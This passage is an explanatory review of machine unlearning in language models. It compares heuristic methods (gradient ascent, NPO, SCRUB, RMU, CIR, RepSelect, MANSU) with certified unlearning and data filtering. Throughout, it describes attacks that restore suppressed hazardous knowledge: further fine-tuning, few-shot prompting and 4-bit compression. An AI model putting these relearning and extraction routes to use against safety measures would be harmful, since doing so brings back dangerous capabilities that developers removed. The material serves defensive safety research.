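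The study covered five heuristic methods. Two of them, gradient ascent and SCRUB, also appeared in the study of minority data. The other three were random labels, which trains the model on random words in place of the right answers; negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes the text to be forgotten less likely than it was under the original model; and NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other facts. The researchers applied each method to two models, both to all parameters and through LoRA, and presented the facts either as sentences or as questions, which made 40 combinations.

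Effectiveness is the average fraction by which the judge's score falls after unlearning, so 1 means that nobody could infer the facts any longer and 0 means no change. Wei and colleagues calculated it first for the target fact alone and then with the supporting facts included. In 33 of the 40 combinations, including them lowered the measured effectiveness by at least 20%. These are some of the results:

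| Model and method | Effectiveness, target fact alone | Effectiveness with supporting facts | Answers about neighboring facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random labels, sentences, all parameters | 0.027 | 0.007 | 99.4% |
| Qwen, NPO, sentences, LoRA | 0.389 | 0.244 | 94.3% |
| Llama, NPO, questions, LoRA | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Qwen, SCRUB, sentences, LoRA | 0.715 | 0.516 | 74.6% |
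| Llama, SCRUB, questions, all parameters | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Llama, NegGrad+, questions, all parameters | 0.956 | 0.904 | 17.5% |

The percentage drops exaggerate some results. The random-labels method lost 74% of its effectiveness on Llama, but it had hardly worked in the first place. The last column matters more for choosing a forget set. Among combinations that left at least 80% of the neighboring answers unchanged, the best effectiveness with supporting facts was 0.585. NegGrad+ reached 0.904 on Llama by disrupting most of the model's answers about related subjects. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 63.3% to 62.7%, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

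Some of the surviving inferences do little more than reword the suppressed fact. After unlearning, Llama or Qwen might no longer confirm that Alexander Morten played for the football club Wanderers F.C., yet still confirm that he worked there. Other inferences require a chain of facts, such as one company owning a second company that owns a building.

Because all five methods are heuristic, the study does not show how a certified method would perform. It also did not include a retrained model, so it does not show how many of the facts would have survived a perfect deletion. The researchers list other limits: the database may lack facts that the models contain, some of the facts extracted from the models may be wrong, and a real adversary may reason better than their judge.

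### Two definitions of success

The paper's definition of success is a departure from Chien's earlier work. There, and in the study of minority data, unlearning succeeds when the unlearned and retrained models are indistinguishable. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a method achieves "γ-knowledge unlearning" of a target fact e if

f(G, e) ≤ γ

where G is the graph of everything the unlearned model still knows and f is a judge's score for how strongly G supports e. There is no forget set of documents and no retrained model in this definition, only a ceiling on what an adversary could work out.

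A perfectly retrained model can fail this test if the retain set supports the fact. A model that answers "Unknown" to everything passes, so the researchers had to measure usefulness separately. The earlier definition doesn't need that separate measure, because a model that matches the retrained one is equally useful.

The newer definition is closer in form to what a safety researcher would want, although the paper applies it only to encyclopedia facts. It is also much harder to prove anything about. Chien's proofs work because the training procedure mathematically determines the retrained model's distribution. The newer definition assumes a judge who knows every relevant relationship between facts, and the researchers have to use people or a language model instead.

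### The case for keeping retraining as the standard

Yoon, Jun and No (*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, 2026) accept that a retrained model may still answer questions about deleted material, and they don't consider this a failure. They argue that if the same information is in data the developer is entitled to use, both the retrained and the unlearned model should be able to give it. A developer who wants the model to withhold it anyway is setting a policy, which they would rather call suppression or alignment. They classify WMDP, a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as a measure of capability suppression.

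Their main reason is precision. Once the developer has fixed the forget set and the training procedure, there is a definite answer to whether unlearning has worked. To judge whether a model has forgotten bomb-making, someone must first decide how much general chemistry that includes.

Matching a retrained model is also a more demanding standard than passing tests of a model's answers. Suppose a company trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems, and later has to unlearn them. It could pass a simple test by teaching the model to refuse those problems, while keeping the improvement in mathematical reasoning. To match a model retrained without the solutions, it would also have to remove whatever part of that improvement the retrained model lacks. Similarly, if a dangerous skill really did come from an identifiable set of documents, the company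 would have to remove the whole skill along with any memorized passages.

A broad forget set is therefore the best hope for using certified unlearning for safety. Triantafillou and colleagues note that untraining and unlearning become the same task when the forget set includes every training example of the behavior, but that specifying this set may be impossible in practice. A developer could choose to delete too much, such as an entire subfield, but would lose the subfield's legitimate uses, and the larger deletion would be harder to certify. Even then, the model might infer some of the missing material from neighboring fields. The approach looks most promising for specialized knowledge that few documents contain and that is hard to derive from anything else.

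Wei and colleagues, who study privacy for minority data, say their method extends to other purposes "whenever the indistinguishability to the retrained model is an appropriate metric". For hazardous knowledge, meeting that condition requires evidence that a model retrained without the data would be safe. The most direct evidence would come from retraining the model and testing it, but unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Where full retraining is impractical, Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the unwanted data entered training. However, a small model may lack a capability that a larger one would acquire from the same retained data. The developer could also test the unlearned model directly for the capability, but the case for safety would then rest on that test, with or without a certificate.

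## What the guarantee implies about relearning and extraction

Testing an unlearned model shows how it behaves now. Someone who has the weights can train it further to restore the removed knowledge (relearning) or look for prompts that bring it out (extraction). A developer cannot try every such attack in advance, but a certificate covers them all because its two inequalities hold for any property of a model, including whether it reveals the knowledge under a given attack.

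### A bound on every attack

Take any procedure that acts on a model and either succeeds or fails, such as a list of prompts, or a fixed amount of further training followed by an exam. It may involve chance, for instance in the order of the training examples. Fix those random choices and call them r. The models on which the procedure then succeeds form a set T_r, so the definition of certified unlearning gives

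P(unlearned model is in T_r) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T_r) + δ

This holds for every r, so it also holds on average over r. The average is the procedure's overall chance of success:

P(success against unlearned model) ≤ e^ε · P(success against retrained model) + δ

The same argument works if the two models are swapped. It holds regardless of the attacker's computing power or knowledge, so it applies even to an attacker who trains on the forget set.

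At an epsilon of 1, ignoring delta, an attack that succeeds against the retrained model 10% of the time can succeed against the unlearned model at most about 27% of the time. An attack that succeeds against the retrained model 60% of the time must succeed against the unlearned model at least about 22% of the time. The same bounds apply to failure rates, which sometimes gives a tighter limit. The second attack fails against the retrained model 40% of the time, so it must fail against the unlearned model at least about 15% of the time and can succeed at most about 85% of the time.

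These are the success rates against the unlearned model that the inequalities allow:

| Success against the retrained model | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9–1.1% | 0.4–2.7% | 0.01–99.3% |
| 10% | 9.0–11.1% | 3.7–27.2% | 0.1–99.4% |
| 60% | 55.8–63.8% | 22.1–85.3% | 0.4–99.7% |
| 90% | 88.9–91.0% | 72.8–96.3% | 0.6–99.9% |

At epsilon 5, the top of the range in one of Chien's experiments, the certificate permits almost anything.

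The bound applies separately to each amount of further training. If 100 steps of relearning restore the knowledge in 10% of retrained models, they can restore it in at most 27% of unlearned models at epsilon 1. The same calculation works for 1,000 or 10,000 steps. A strict certificate therefore rules out most traces of the forget set in the weights that would make relearning faster than learning from nothing.

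The unlearned model also shares the retrained model's weaknesses. If the retrained model learns a dangerous skill from a modest amount of biology text in 90% of runs, the unlearned model must learn it from the same text in at least 73% of runs.

### What the bound leaves out

The probabilities describe repeated runs of training and unlearning, but a developer usually releases one model. A 27% limit on an attack's success is an average over those runs, so the chance of success on the released model can be higher. If the attack involves no randomness, it either always works on that model or never does. An attacker can also try many prompts. The bound still holds for the whole series, but it then depends on the chance that the same series succeeds against the retrained model, which may be far higher than the chance for a single prompt.

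A developer who produces ten unlearned models and releases the one with the best test scores has followed a different procedure from the one in the proof. For the guarantee to apply, the proof would have to account for the selection.

The certificate does not protect against someone who has the original weights, because that person already has the dangerous capability. Comparing the old and new weights can also reveal what the developer deleted, even when the deletion is perfect. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of ten employees as $50,000, then removes one person and publishes an average of $48,000 for the other nine. The removed person must have earned 10 × $50,000 − 9 × $48,000 = $68,000, even though the second average is exactly what the company would have published if that person had never been in the data. Noise in the original training can make such a comparison less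 revealing, but the unlearning inequalities apply only to the new model and do not require that noise.

### How much returns after heuristic unlearning

Heuristic methods have no such bound, and they would still lack one even if the unlearned model's answers matched a retrained model's perfectly. An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* demonstrates this. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and an "oracle" on English text alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical in both languages.

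When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the imitator regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same oracle learned Korean only about as fast as the oracle did, so the first imitator's advantage must have come from its old weights. A strict certificate would have ruled out that advantage, because Chien's inequalities cover the weights as well as the outputs.

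Further training can weaken unlearning even when the training data is unrelated to the removed material. *Exclusive Unlearning* reports that fine-tuning on 400 ordinary instruction-following examples raised the success rate of attacks on its unlearned model to about 40%.

One explanation is that unlearning mostly damages features that many facts share. In a small Llama model, a step that suppresses "The capital of France is Paris" also suppresses "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that fine-tuning easily repairs these shared features because they also appear in the attacker's data. Their method, CIR, removes the most common features from each update and leaves those more specific to the unwanted fact.

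They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on some facts and tested it on others from the same field. The drop in accuracy that remained after fine-tuning was 80 times as large as the best rival method's in biology and 30 times as large in cybersecurity. These ratios partly reflect how little the rivals achieved. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the best rival's lasting drop in biology was at most 1.25 points.

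Sondej and Yang stopped CIR as soon as its loss on ordinary Wikipedia text rose by 0.1%. In 50 runs that continued past this point, fine-tuning could undo the unlearning done after it but generally not the unlearning done before it. This suggests that damage to general performance is a sign of shallow forgetting. The final tests covered only 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and Sondej and Yang expect full protection to require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts.

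The follow-up, *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), used five datasets and three models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. In all 15 combinations of dataset and model, the reduction that survived fine-tuning was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five rival methods, which included NPO. These are the average probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to each token, or word fragment, of the correct answers to hazardous biology questions.

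| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on related hazardous facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Fine-tuning on general biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Compression to 4 bits per parameter | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

NPO had little effect at first because every method had to stop at the same small loss in general performance. When the researchers instead tuned the methods to resist prompting, NPO cut the model's score on the biology questions from 0.495 to 0.139. But with five example questions and answers in the prompt, the score rose to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517 with the same examples. RepSelect's score was 0.001.

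RepSelect did less well on other measurements. When the fine-tuned model wrote its own answers, they contained 16.9% of the words in the correct ones, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for the best rival. Some of that overlap must be common words, but the gap is narrower than the one in the table. The effect was also smaller for harmful tendencies. On questions about animal abuse, the probability of a harmful answer after fine-tuning was only 13% lower, in relative terms, than without unlearning.

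Sondej and colleagues also prove a theorem about robustness. If an attacker's change to one layer is a multiple of the gradient on the forget set, the theorem gives how much of that change can overlap with the change made by RepSelect. The theorem does not bound the chance that an attack succeeds, and an attacker need not satisfy the assumption.

### When compression brings knowledge back

Compression is a separate risk because developers and users routinely compress models to cut running costs. A common format rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) calculate in *Forgetting That Sticks* that unlearning spread over all 8 billion parameters of a Llama model may change each one by about 0.000002, while the smallest gap between levels is about 0.0008. Rounding can therefore erase most of the change.

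Gradient ascent lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 76.3% to 26.0%, and compression then raised it to 31.0%. Gradient ascent also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 60.3% to 23.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The largest rebound was on the cybersecurity questions with another model, Qwen-3-8B, where compression raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points after one unlearning method.

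Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, changes about 3% of the parameters and enlarges any change that is too small. In the Llama model, accuracy on the biology questions fell to 43.0% after unlearning and 39.0% after compression, while the MMLU score was 57.3%. In Qwen-3-8B, the biology score fell from 80.3% to 61.7% after unlearning and 58.1% after compression. Compression did not restore the knowledge, but much of it remained. NPO did almost as well on the Llama model, at 44.3% before compression and 42.3% after.

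Part of the further drop may be ordinary damage from compression. Sadhu and colleagues did not report scores for the original models after compression, so their results can't rule this out. In the RepSelect experiments, compression alone reduced the original model's answer probability from 16.0% to 14.7%.

MANSU has a proof that its changes survive rounding, but the proof applies only if each change is at least as large as the gap between rounding levels at that parameter. The method uses the smallest gap on an uneven scale, so changes may still round away where the gaps are larger. A change can also survive rounding without removing any knowledge. A certificate that the unlearned model is close to the retrained model would need no separate proof for compression, because compression is just another procedure applied to the model.

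### Models that never saw the data

A certified model inherits the retrained model's weaknesses, so it matters how easily a model can learn hazardous material it has never seen. In the largest experiment on this, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, removing documents related to biological threats from some models' data. The stricter filter dropped every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

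The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best defenses added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a heuristic defense that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

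The filtered models still did well on 1,000 questions when each came with a passage containing the answer, as did the unfiltered model. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the passage, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. Even a perfect certificate would not prevent a model from using such a passage, because it would guarantee only that the model matches one that never saw the data, and that model could use the passage too.

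O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 300 million tokens a very large amount, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests, fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) offers a more direct comparison with heuristic unlearning. One model had unlearned the material through RMU, which pushes a model's internal response to unwanted text in a random direction. It needed at most 50 steps, or 13 million tokens, to catch up with a model trained on all the data. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens.

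Filtering can also work on individual tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. At the largest size, a model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The factor for document filtering was only about 30, so removing whole documents evidently left a lot of medical content in the training data. Token filtering was also about ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

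A filtered model can still learn the removed subject very easily. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine, and removed the documents with the most medical content, which held 20% of the tokens. Their largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about 1/200,000 of the pretraining text, to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model. Adding RMU to filtering raised this only to 150,000 tokens.

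The difference from *Deep Ignorance* probably has much to do with the measurements. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, particularly if it already knows biology. But answering questions about specific biological threats requires facts that may appear in few places.

Glarou and Jaggi made the model harder to teach by adding a step of gradient ascent on medical documents after every 50 steps of pretraining. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and lost little general performance. A strict certificate of closeness to the filtered model limits how much harder an unlearned model can be to teach, as well as how much easier. Suppose 0.10 million tokens are enough to teach the filtered model in 99% of runs. At epsilon 1, the certificate would require the same training to work on the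 unlearned model in at least 97% of runs, and the more resistant model could not meet that requirement.

### What a perfect certificate would buy

When epsilon and delta are both zero, every attack succeeds equally often against the unlearned and retrained models. Researchers can therefore study how much protection such a certificate would give before anyone has one, by training a model without the data and attacking it. The filtering experiments come close to this. O'Brien and colleagues kept the total amount of training the same by repeating some of the remaining text or substituting other documents, much as Chien's proofs replace deleted records instead of shrinking the dataset.

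Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, can approximate training on filtered data with less compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers first suppressed a capability with a heuristic method, then trained a new model to imitate the suppressed one. The new model resisted relearning much better than the suppressed model, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

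UNDO, their variant that needs less computation, starts with a partly randomized copy of the suppressed model. In small experiments with languages and arithmetic, its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as filtering the training data did, while using 60–80% of the computation and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the data. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, UNDO also slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

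UNDO resembles the certified method that shrinks a network's parameters, adds noise and trains it again on retained data. But UNDO doesn't limit the length of its gradients or calculate epsilon. It also learns from a teacher model that has seen the forget set, so a proof would have to bound how much information about that set the teacher passes on.

The experiments on filtered models show how some models trained without the data respond to particular attacks. They also don't guarantee resistance to other attacks, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger ones may exist. Applying their results to an unlearned model would still require proof that it is close to the filtered model. The filters removed 8% of documents in one study and 20% of tokens in another, and Chien's bounds are weakest for such large deletions.

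It is also unclear how well results from small filtered models carry over to larger ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering set larger models back further. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, however, the number of tokens needed to teach a filtered model fell slightly, from 0.13 million at 113 million parameters to 0.10 million at a billion.
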